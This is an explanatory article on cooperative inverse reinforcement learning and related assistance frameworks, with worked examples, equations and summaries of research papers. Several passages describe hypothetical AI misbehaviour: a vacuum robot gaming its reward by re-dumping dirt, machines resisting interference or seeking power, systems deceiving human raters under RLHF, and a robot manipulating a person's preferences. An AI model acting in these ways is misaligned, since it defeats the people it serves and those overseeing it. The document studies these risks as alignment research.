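# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and other frameworks for agents that serve humans whose objectives they do not know

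## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing beforehand what the person wants. The model is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, where "robot" means any artificial agent, including software. Both players receive the same reward, but only H knows the reward function, so R has to work out what H wants from H's actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Most people who work on it now call it the assistance game.

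Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee as an example. A robot that watches a person's morning routine can learn that the person wants coffee by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The robot should then bring the person coffee, but if it adopted the inferred reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. They call this flaw easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and having it use what it learns about coffee to serve that objective.

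Their other complaint about plain inverse reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. The method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible while the robot watches, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because a good one would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup and get it wrong. None of this fits a framework with an expert and a passive observer, so they proposed a game with two active players.

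### Why not just write the objective down?

The obvious alternative is to tell the machine what to do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning against relying on that in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to step in, he wrote, they had better make sure that the purpose built into it is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does exactly what its program requires, but the owner left out that he wanted to sell the bottles.

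Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a smaller example from a standard AI textbook. Someone rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot each time it cleans up dirt, which sounds reasonable. The robot then earns the most reward by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor.

Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley researchers, thinks the trouble lies in how the field defines its task. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" in which people supply an objective and the machine does the rest. This works for chess, but he argues that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly. He also argues that a capable enough machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and resist interference, since both help it reach its goal. The vacuum cleaner and the bottle factory show that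 an objective can look fine to its author and still be wrong, but the claim that a machine would resist its owners rests on the argument about capable optimisers, not on these examples.

### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

In an example set in a kitchen, H wants either coffee or tea, and R can make either drink or wait. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The episode ends once R serves a drink.

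Suppose first that R knows H wants coffee. R then faces a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

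Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, coffee now is worth 1, coffee one step later 0.9, and coffee two steps later 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. The same arithmetic explains why the vacuum cleaner keeps collecting the same dirt. With one pile on the floor, cleaning it up and stopping earns 1. Collecting that pile every second step, for ever, earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so the vacuum cleaner is correctly optimising the wrong reward function.

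Now suppose R does not know which drink H wants. A decision process in which the agent cannot see part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Here the hidden part is the reward parameter θ, which determines H's reward function. The set of values R considers possible is Θ = {coffee, tea}. R's belief is its probability distribution over Θ, which starts at one half for each drink.

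R revises its belief by Bayes' rule when H does something. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that H would have acted this way under that θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To do this R needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each human action is, given θ. The usual choice is the noisily rational (or "Boltzmann-rational") human, who mostly picks good actions but sometimes errs:

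P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward H can expect after taking action a in state s, if her parameter is θ. The number β ≥ 0 measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

Suppose reaching for the right tin has a Q of 1, reaching for the wrong one has a Q of 0, and β = 2. Someone who wants coffee then reaches for the coffee tin with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and someone who wants tea reaches for it by mistake with probability about 0.12. If H reaches for the coffee tin, R's probability that H wants coffee rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. If H next reaches for the tea tin, that probability falls back to 0.5.

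R's conclusion depends heavily on the β it assumes. The same single reach would have moved R's belief to 0.62 with β = 0.5 and to 0.99 with β = 5.

Researchers use this formula partly out of habit, and *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also gives a principled reason to use it, proving that if we assume only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the formula gives the distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy). Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. This makes the formula a good starting point, but it doesn't show that people err this way. The formula also leaves out learning. To describe someone who is still finding out what she likes, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption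 that her estimates converge to the truth over time.

R can use its belief and its model of the human to work out whether to wait. At even odds, making a drink immediately has an expected reward of 0.5. Waiting one step to see which tin H reaches for, and then making that drink, has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.88, or 0.79. R does better to watch first, even though its reward function has no term for curiosity or politeness. After one look it should act, because a second look takes another step and could at most bring R back to even odds.

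But suppose H has left the house, so that R can learn nothing more. Each drink is worth 0.5 on average, and R may as well make one. Russell makes the general point that if nothing can resolve the uncertainty about the objective, R can average over it and get an ordinary problem with a definite objective. The averaging is invalid only when more evidence may arrive. So this kind of robot differs from the standard model because it may learn more from H, not merely because it is uncertain. Much of the later argument over whether such robots accept correction depends on this distinction.

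The calculation becomes impractical in larger problems. *Reinforcement Learning* calls exact computation of beliefs and optimal policies in general POMDPs "wildly intractable".

So far we have treated H as a source of evidence with fixed habits. In a game, she also chooses how to act. An assistance game is a common-payoff game, meaning that both players receive the same reward in every outcome. Economists have long studied how employers design incentives for employees who have their own interests. R has no separate interests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment here arises entirely because H knows something R does not. That conclusion follows from the definition of the game. Whether anyone can build a machine whose payoff is the human's reward is a separate engineering problem.

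H and R must still coordinate even though they share a payoff. A player's best response is the policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. If R's policy is to make the drink whose tin H touches, her best response is to touch the tin she wants. If R's policy is to make the *other* drink, she should touch the tin she doesn't want. Either convention earns the full reward when both players follow it, but they earn nothing if they follow different ones. R's interpretation of a gesture therefore has to depend on H's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

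### Where the idea came from

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are too many of these for behaviour alone to identify the right one. H's reach for the coffee tin fits a wish for coffee, but also a wish for whatever is on the left of the shelf, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell handled this with heuristics, preferring reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. A Bayesian robot uses a prior instead, so the difficulty becomes choosing the prior.

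A second line of work started from assistance. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes a helper that watches a person and picks actions to lower the overall cost of reaching a goal it cannot see, such as a dish the person means to cook or a folder she means to open. The longer version, published in 2014, calls the model a hidden-goal MDP. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues tested the approach with human subjects in two game-like environments and on folder navigation on a desktop computer, and report that it substantially reduced users' effort in all three. This is better evidence of practical use than most later work on assistance games offers, though the tasks were narrow.

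The 2016 paper joined the two lines of research. It describes the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL that differs mainly in how it treats the human. Fern and colleagues give the person a fixed policy, which need not be optimal, and make it part of the environment. In CIRL she is a player who can change her behavior because the robot is watching, so the model can give her a reason to teach it, which a fixed policy cannot.

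Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* presents the idea to a general audience as three principles for building AI systems. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the kitchen example, these principles correspond to the shared reward, the even odds at the start and the reach for the tin. Russell presents assistance games as the precise form of the idea.

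The new name spread at about the same time. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a paper about robots that serve several people at once, puts "assistance games" first and gives the older name in brackets. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the games back to both the hidden-goal MDP and CIRL. It also notes that earlier examples had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. Theorists are still extending the framework. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), both players learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds.

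*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, describes existing alignment methods as modelling a person's preferences with a single static reward function and training the system to optimise it.

### Three meanings of "the objective stays the same"

People who want a safe assistant often ask that its objective stay fixed. This can mean three different things, and the later checks test each one.

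A fixed objective can mean that R always serves H's reward. If R first believes that H wants tea and later that she wants coffee, its behaviour changes but its objective doesn't, because it was trying to get H the drink she wants all along. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term in this sense. R's objective is fixed in this way by the definition of an assistance game, but we would have to verify that the same is true of a machine that somebody has built and trained.

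It can also mean that H's θ does not change. The 2016 definition makes the reward parameters static, and Fern and colleagues hold the goal constant within an episode. One unchanging θ can still encode preferences that depend on the time of day, such as "coffee in the morning, tea after four". The assumption fails when the person comes to judge the same outcome differently. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who for her health tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later asks it to forget that and help her order some. Alice has had two reward functions, and the static model does not specify which one the assistant should follow.

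Finally, it can mean that R alters neither its own objective nor H's. Suppose tea is quicker to make than coffee. A robot that could persuade H to prefer tea would collect its reward sooner, while always serving her reward as it stood at the time. A model with a static θ contains no such action, so a theorem proved in that model doesn't rule out this behaviour. Russell thinks something similar already happens on social media, where systems that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, although the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote. A robot that can rewrite its own code could also replace the objective it started with. It may have reasons to preserve that objective, but this helps only if the objective was right to begin with.

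## Writing the problem down as a game

To build or analyse an assistant of this kind, someone first has to fill in a fixed list of ingredients. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a Markov game, meaning an MDP with more than one player, in which both players have the same payoffs. They write it as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task that makes each item concrete. H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). R doesn't know which, and H can't simply tell it.

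- S is the set of world states. In the cooking task, a state records how much of each ingredient the two have prepared.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to H and to R. The two sets can differ, but here each player can prepare one unit of any ingredient, or nothing.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, here sandwich and soup. A parameter can be anything that pins down the goal. For a coding assistant, *AssistanceZero* suggests a set of test cases that the program should pass.
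- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function that both players share. It pays 1 if they make the meal H wants and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, for instance an empty worktop and even odds on the two meals.
- γ is the discount factor.

At the start of the game, s₀ and θ are drawn at random from P₀. H sees θ and R does not, but both know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and T determines the next state. The reward counts towards R's total, but R can't learn from it because R's policy πᴿ is a function from the history of states and actions, without rewards, to R's next action. H's policy πᴴ takes the same history plus θ.

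Later papers change these rules, so it helps to check which version a result uses. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, H moves first in each step and R sees her action before choosing its own, so R can respond to a signal immediately. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses the same order, but R also sees the reward after each round. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define the game more broadly, allowing either player to go first or both to move together.

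The value of a pair of policies is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The average is taken over θ as well as over chance events in the world, so J measures how well the pair performs across all the people R might be serving. An optimal policy pair maximises J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for such a pair to a POMDP, which means R needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

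They also warn that finding an optimal pair is not the same as solving the game. The optimal pair is the best that H and R could do if they agreed on everything before H learned θ, and real people don't make such agreements with their robots. Malik and colleagues add that R's half of the pair is optimal only if H always picks her optimal action, which they call unrealistic.

H and R can do badly even when their policies are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), proves this with a grid world that may contain lava. Half of the possible values of θ put a reward on lava, and the other half put an equal penalty on it but are otherwise the same. H gives her demonstration in a place without lava, where several routes are equally good. If she picks among them at random, R learns nothing about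 lava and later has to guess. Neither player can improve on this alone, because R ignores H's choice of route and that choice carries no information. If they had agreed that one route means "lava is good" and another "lava is bad", R would always know whether lava is good.

### Why H teaches and R learns

Nothing in the tuple pays H for teaching or R for learning. Both happen because R's later actions depend on what it believes.

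H's action affects J through the reward it earns, the state it leads to, and its effect on R's belief. A better-informed R chooses better actions, and H receives the reward for those too. She should therefore accept a worse result now whenever the improvement in R's later help is worth more. In the cooking task, she gives up nothing by informing R, because the order of the ingredients wouldn't matter if she were making soup alone. With R watching, she should start with the tomatoes, since only soup needs them. If she started with bread, R might not know which dish she was making.

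R learns because what it finds out could change what it does, which is also why it waited in the kitchen example. Information that couldn't change its actions has no value to it. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell applied this to a robot that can only design computer chips. Such a robot would learn what H wants from a chip but wouldn't try to learn her other preferences, even if no one told it that the task is narrow.

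This differs from earlier work on optimal teaching, which made the learner's progress the objective. In an assistance game, H teaches only as much as the help she gets in return makes worthwhile. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained to play an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

### Paperclips and staples

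Robots often learn from people by apprenticeship, where a person demonstrates a task and then leaves the robot to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as apprenticeship CIRL, a turn-based game with two phases. In the learning phase H and R take turns, and in the deployment phase R acts alone.

Their example has one action in each phase. H needs paperclips and staples. She can make two items in total: two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. R can make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. The state records how many of each H owns and which round it is. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start, and p paperclips and q staples earn a reward of

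θp + (1 − θ)q

If θ is 0.8, a paperclip is worth 0.8 and a staple 0.2. H makes her two items while R watches, and then R makes its batch and the game ends. We can ignore discounting and work backwards from R's move.

By the time R acts, it will learn nothing more about θ. Write m for the mean of its belief. The expected reward from making p paperclips and q staples is

E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = mp + (1 − m)q

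Only the mean appears, so R should act as it would if it knew that θ equalled m. Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper gives this result for the deployment phase of apprenticeship games in general. The calculation depends on the reward being linear in θ. Otherwise, R has to average the possible reward functions themselves, and the result may differ from the reward function at the average θ.

Suppose that H makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. If R sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean m = 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips. In general, R should make 90 staples when m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips when m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

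If H acts like the expert that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes, she earns as much as possible on her own turn and ignores the effect on R. Two staples earn her 2(1 − θ), one of each earns 1, and two paperclips earn 2θ. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

R's best response to this expert is to infer θ by inverse reinforcement learning and act on the mean. Two staples tell R that θ is below 0.5, so the mean is 0.25 and R makes 90 staples. Two paperclips lead to 90 paperclips in the same way, and one of each leads to 50 of each. If H knows that R will respond like this, she is really choosing between three totals:

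| H makes | R then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

H should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446), where 92(1 − θ) = 51, and 51/92 (about 0.554), where 92θ = 51. Below that range she should make two staples, and above it two paperclips. At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples and gets 46.92, while a teacher makes one of each and gets 51. The teacher loses 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.10 on R's batch.

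R has no reason to change its responses once H teaches in this way. If H makes one of each, R can now infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, where the mean is still 0.5, and if H makes two staples, R should still make staples. The teaching policy and R's policy are therefore best responses to each other, unlike the expert policy and R's policy. By Theorem 3, there are apprenticeship games in which H's best response to a robot that expects an expert is to depart from the expert policy.

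Teaching helps here because R has three useful batches and H can send three signals. An expert would use the middle signal only if θ were exactly 0.5, which has zero probability when θ is uniformly distributed.

The theorem shows that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but the example gives little idea of how much this matters. θ falls in the teaching range only about 11% of the time. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and R earn 69, and the teacher and R earn about 69.27.

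One reviewer for NIPS 2016, the conference that accepted the paper, asked whether the result arises only because H and R have different actions. In this example it does, because if R could make only the two items H can make, the three totals would be 4(1 − θ), 2 and 4θ, and the expert's choice would be best for every θ. Another reviewer thought the proof of Theorem 3 was mathematically unsound. The dissertation gives the full calculation, with the totals of 92, 51 and 92, and the calculation is correct.

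Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers of apprenticeship systems to expect experienced users to demonstrate whatever teaches fastest. If a system assumes expert demonstrations, its users have a reason to give other kinds. In the example, this doesn't harm R's choice of batch, but it makes R's belief wrong. When H makes one of each at θ = 0.46, a robot that expects an expert becomes certain that θ is 0.5.

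### The navigation experiment

The 2016 paper also tests expert against instructive demonstrations on a larger problem, in which H and R have the same moves. The world is a grid, and each square's reward depends on how close it is to each of either 3 or 10 landmarks. θ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. In the learning phase, H steers R along one path from the middle of the map, and R estimates θ from that path using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm. R then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself.

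The expert heads for the most rewarding square and stays there. The instructive demonstrator instead picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total amount of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total that R would expect, on average, from someone whose parameter is θ. The first term is the reward from the path, the second is a penalty for paths that would mislead R, and η sets the balance between them. This only approximates H's best response, which would take too long to compute exactly. In the paper's illustrated example, two areas have high reward. The expert visits one of them and the instructive demonstrator visits both, so R learns much more about the map from the instructive demonstrator.

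Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 values of θ and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was regret, the reward R loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They also measured how far the estimate was from the true θ, and how much the behaviour predicted from the estimate differed from the behaviour predicted from the true θ. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with an F statistic above 962 each time (p < 0.0001). A value that large rules out luck in the sampling of θ but doesn't give the size of the effect, which Hadfield-Menell reports in his dissertation. With 3 features, regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2, and with 10 features it fell from 16.1 to 4.3.

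With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the distance between R's estimate and the true θ fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. R had learned enough to act fairly well but was still quite wrong about the weights.

A second experiment varied how close to optimal R expects H to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. R learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects H to behave randomly. But if R expects perfection, H cannot show R which θ is hers, because many values of θ share the same perfect path. If R allows for some error, slightly different paths can point to different values.

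The "human" in these experiments was a program. The instructive demonstrator knew which algorithm R was running and could calculate what R would expect, and the experimenters tuned η before the game began. The results therefore show how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but not whether people teach like this. One NIPS reviewer wanted results from real data. Another asked whether the advantage might come from allowing only a single demonstration, which seems plausible, since the instructive path is chosen to approximate in one trip what R would expect to see on average over many.

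*AssistanceZero*, a later paper on a different assistance game, reports that human participants needed significantly fewer actions to complete building tasks in Minecraft with its assistant than without one. The study didn't compare expert with instructive demonstrations.

### What the formulation assumes

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he and his co-authors meant CIRL to be the simplest base case of an assistance game. He said the real situation has several people, changing rewards and "partial information up the wazoo". Before relying on a theorem about CIRL games, it helps to check whether CIRL's assumptions hold in the case at hand.

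1. θ is static. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows a new θ in every round, but only if the whole sequence is independent of what the players do. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, it proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist. Carroll and colleagues define a "dynamic-reward" MDP in which the AI's own actions can change θ.

2. H knows θ. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee doesn't, and her first choice between them says little about what she likes. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a variant called the assistive multi-armed bandit, where H finds out her preferences by trying things. He also pointed out a tension with the first assumption. If θ represents something like H's overall welfare, it may well be static, but she may not know it. If it represents how she feels today, her behaviour is a better guide to it, but it will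 change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that there may be no true θ to know. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought, then no single utility function captures them. Making Θ larger doesn't answer this, because R is still only uncertain about which utility function H has.

3. H and R share a prior. H needs to know R's prior to predict what R will conclude from her actions. One of the NIPS reviewers found this strange and suggested treating P₀ simply as R's own initial belief, but that doesn't explain how H would know it. The prior also has to include the truth. As Filan noted, evidence can correct a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not one that leaves out the right answer. Hadfield-Menell's example was a social media company whose system has features for how much people engage with the site and none for how much they regret it.

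4. Both players see the whole state of the world, so θ is the only secret. Emmons and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a set of possible observations for each player and a probability for each observation. R can then know things that H doesn't.

5. R's own code is not part of the state. The policy πᴿ is a function that sits outside the tuple, and no action in Aᴴ or Aᴿ can alter it. In the basic game, then, H can't retrain R halfway through, and R can't rewrite itself or replace r with something easier to satisfy. Anyone who wants to study an off switch has to add it to the states and actions. To study self-modification, they have to put a description of R's program into S and let that program determine what R does next.

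## Choosing among the related frameworks

Several other models of a machine that serves a person, some older than CIRL, change one or more of these assumptions. To choose among them, it helps to ask who knows the objective, whether H takes R into account when she acts, whether R finishes learning before it starts acting, and what R maximises.

| Framework | Who knows the objective? | Does H anticipate R? | Are learning and acting separate? | What does R maximise? |
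|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | H | Yes | Only in the apprenticeship version | H's expected reward |
| Hidden-goal decision process | H | No | No | Chance of meeting H's goal, less the cost of helping |
| Supervision POMDP | H, though her orders can be wrong | No | No | H's expected reward |
| Reward learning | H | Usually not | Yes | A reward function estimated from H's feedback |
| Inverse reward design | The designer, who writes it down imperfectly | Only in the environments she had in mind | Yes | Reward in the worst plausible case |
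| Interactive inverse reinforcement learning | H | Yes, she sees R's policy first | No | H's reward, given how she responds |
| Assistive bandit | Nobody at first; H learns by trying | Not in general | No | Total reward |
| Multi-principal assistance game | Each human knows her own | Yes, and she may mislead it | In the apprenticeship version | Usually the sum of the humans' rewards |
| Empowerment | H, but R never infers it | No | Depends on the method | H's influence over future states |

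### Watching someone work, and taking orders

In the hidden-goal decision process of Fern and colleagues, H is part of the environment, and R helps if the help is likely to be worth its cost. *NOPA* (2023), a later system for household helpers, uses a simple version of this rule. The helper's expected reward is the probability that the current state satisfies H's goal, given her past actions, minus the cost of the helper's action. If the helper is 70% sure that H wants the table laid, it should lay the table only if doing so costs less than 0.7.

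Because H doesn't respond to R, the builder only needs a model of how people act on their own. But R misses some of what H tells it. In the cooking task, suppose H starts with bread. A robot that knows she is teaching can conclude that she wants a sandwich, because if she wanted soup, she would have started with the tomatoes. A hidden-goal helper can't, because both dishes need bread.

In other settings, H gives instructions and R does all the work. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a supervision POMDP in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) and use it to study when R should obey. At each step, H orders an action and R then chooses its own action. The order doesn't itself change the world, so it matters only as evidence about θ. H's orders depend on the current state and θ, and she doesn't adjust them for how R will interpret them. In one of their examples, a self-driving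 car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Their β divides Q, whereas the β in the formula given earlier multiplies it, so a large β in their paper means an unreliable human.

### Learning first and acting later

Reward learning has two phases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their judgements, then trains the system to score well on it. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on his early work on assistance, Lawrence Chan says this approach had become the default in AI by 2022.

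Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe such methods as special cases of the assistance game in which H's actions only inform R. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, more precisely describe reward learning as assistance in which H only communicates in a first phase and R only acts in a second.

In a slightly changed version of the coffee-and-tea example, separating learning from acting lowers the reward. Suppose H is out at step 0 and both drinks need hot water. R can boil the water at step 0, ask H what she wants at step 1 and serve it at step 2, for a reward of 0.9², or 0.81. A robot that must finish learning before it acts waits at step 0, asks at step 1, boils the water at step 2 and serves at step 3, for 0.73. If it skips the question and guesses, it can serve at step 1, but its expected reward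 is only 0.45.

R also can't wait to ask a question until it becomes relevant. Shah and colleagues give the example of a robot baking a pie, which needs to know how H wants spoiled ingredients thrown away only if some turn out to be spoiled. And R can't learn from H's actions while the two of them are working.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a game in which R will learn the true reward function at some later time. The solution trades off expected reward now against R's ability to optimise a range of possible reward functions later. Boiling the water is good for both. A robot that expects no further information has no such reason to preserve its ability to optimise other reward functions.

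Another criticism of RLHF, made in *AssistanceZero*, is that it gives the system an incentive to deceive. If a system's reward comes from people's judgements, an answer that only looks good to them earns as much as one that is good. In an assistance game, their judgements are only evidence about θ, so fooling them earns nothing. I think this is a real advantage of assistance games, but a developer still has to train R somehow. *AssistanceZero* and the bandit experiments described below do it in simulation, where the experimenter chooses θ and so can compute the true reward. Unlike RLHF, this requires a simulated human who behaves enough like a real one.

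Chan thinks that assistance games gained little traction because they were too hard to apply to large models in complicated settings, and that the theory wasn't very fruitful. By the time he wrote this, *AssistanceZero* had helped real people in Minecraft, though a general-purpose chatbot has to deal with a far wider range of goals.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers often write down a reward function, and they can get it wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), R treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it.

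Inverse reward design assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environments she has in mind. If w̃ is the written reward, w* the true one and M̃ the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃])

Here β measures how good a designer Alice is. R applies Bayes' rule to get a belief about w*. The training environment contains no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about the weight on lava, and R's belief about that weight stays at the prior.

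Uncertainty alone doesn't keep R out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1, and R can take a 4-step route that crosses one lava square or a 6-step route around it. R thinks the lava square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, which averages to zero. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes the short route, which has an expected reward of −4, compared with −6 for the long one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have R sample possible reward functions from its belief and choose the path with the best worst case. The short route could earn −14, while the long route always earns −6, so R goes around.

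In their simulations, R first encountered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no sensor reading specific to lava. Both robots did worse when they relied on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions, which would turn the problem back into an assistance game. The prior also has to include something close to the true reward, as in CIRL.

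### Letting the robot move first

H's reach for the coffee tin could mean that she wants coffee or that she wants whatever stands on the left of the shelf. If R can swap the tins and watch her reach again, it can tell which explanation is right. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) builds a framework on this idea. In each episode R commits to a policy, H sees it and responds, and R learns from her response. By choosing its policy, R in effect designs the environment in which H acts.

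They prove that a single well-chosen policy can reveal the reward function, up to rescaling and adding a constant, neither of which affects what is optimal. This avoids the old problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but only if H responds perfectly, R sees her complete policy, and R can create any environment dynamics. They call this last assumption very strong, and point out that R can often cooperate optimally without identifying the reward exactly.

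Their experiments require less. In one, H moves a cart around a 7 × 7 grid towards three prizes whose locations only she knows, while R unlocks two doors at each step. With a simulated H who sometimes makes mistakes, R improved much faster when it watched her in different mazes than when it watched her repeatedly in the same one. So a developer who can collect only a few demonstrations should vary the conditions in which people give them.

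### Helping someone who doesn't know what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where neither H nor R knows θ at the start. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, H suggests an arm and R decides which arm to pull. H sees the payoff, while R sees only her suggestions. Regret is the payoff the pair loses by not always pulling the best arm.

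If H already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, R can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and the total expected regret stays finite however long they play. The same rule can fail if H is still learning which arm is best. Suppose her first cup of tea is bad and her first coffee is decent. She asks for coffee, R keeps making coffee, and they never find out that she would usually prefer tea. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair can get stuck like this forever.

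R can avoid the trap by trying every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulling the arm H has suggested most often. The average regret per round then goes to zero if H most often suggests the arm with the best results so far.

Someone who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than someone who learns well. One example is a person who repeats her last choice if it gave a reward and switches at random if it didn't. By herself she never settles on the best arm. But when rewards are either 0 or 1, R can infer the last reward exactly from her next suggestion, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, she and R had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

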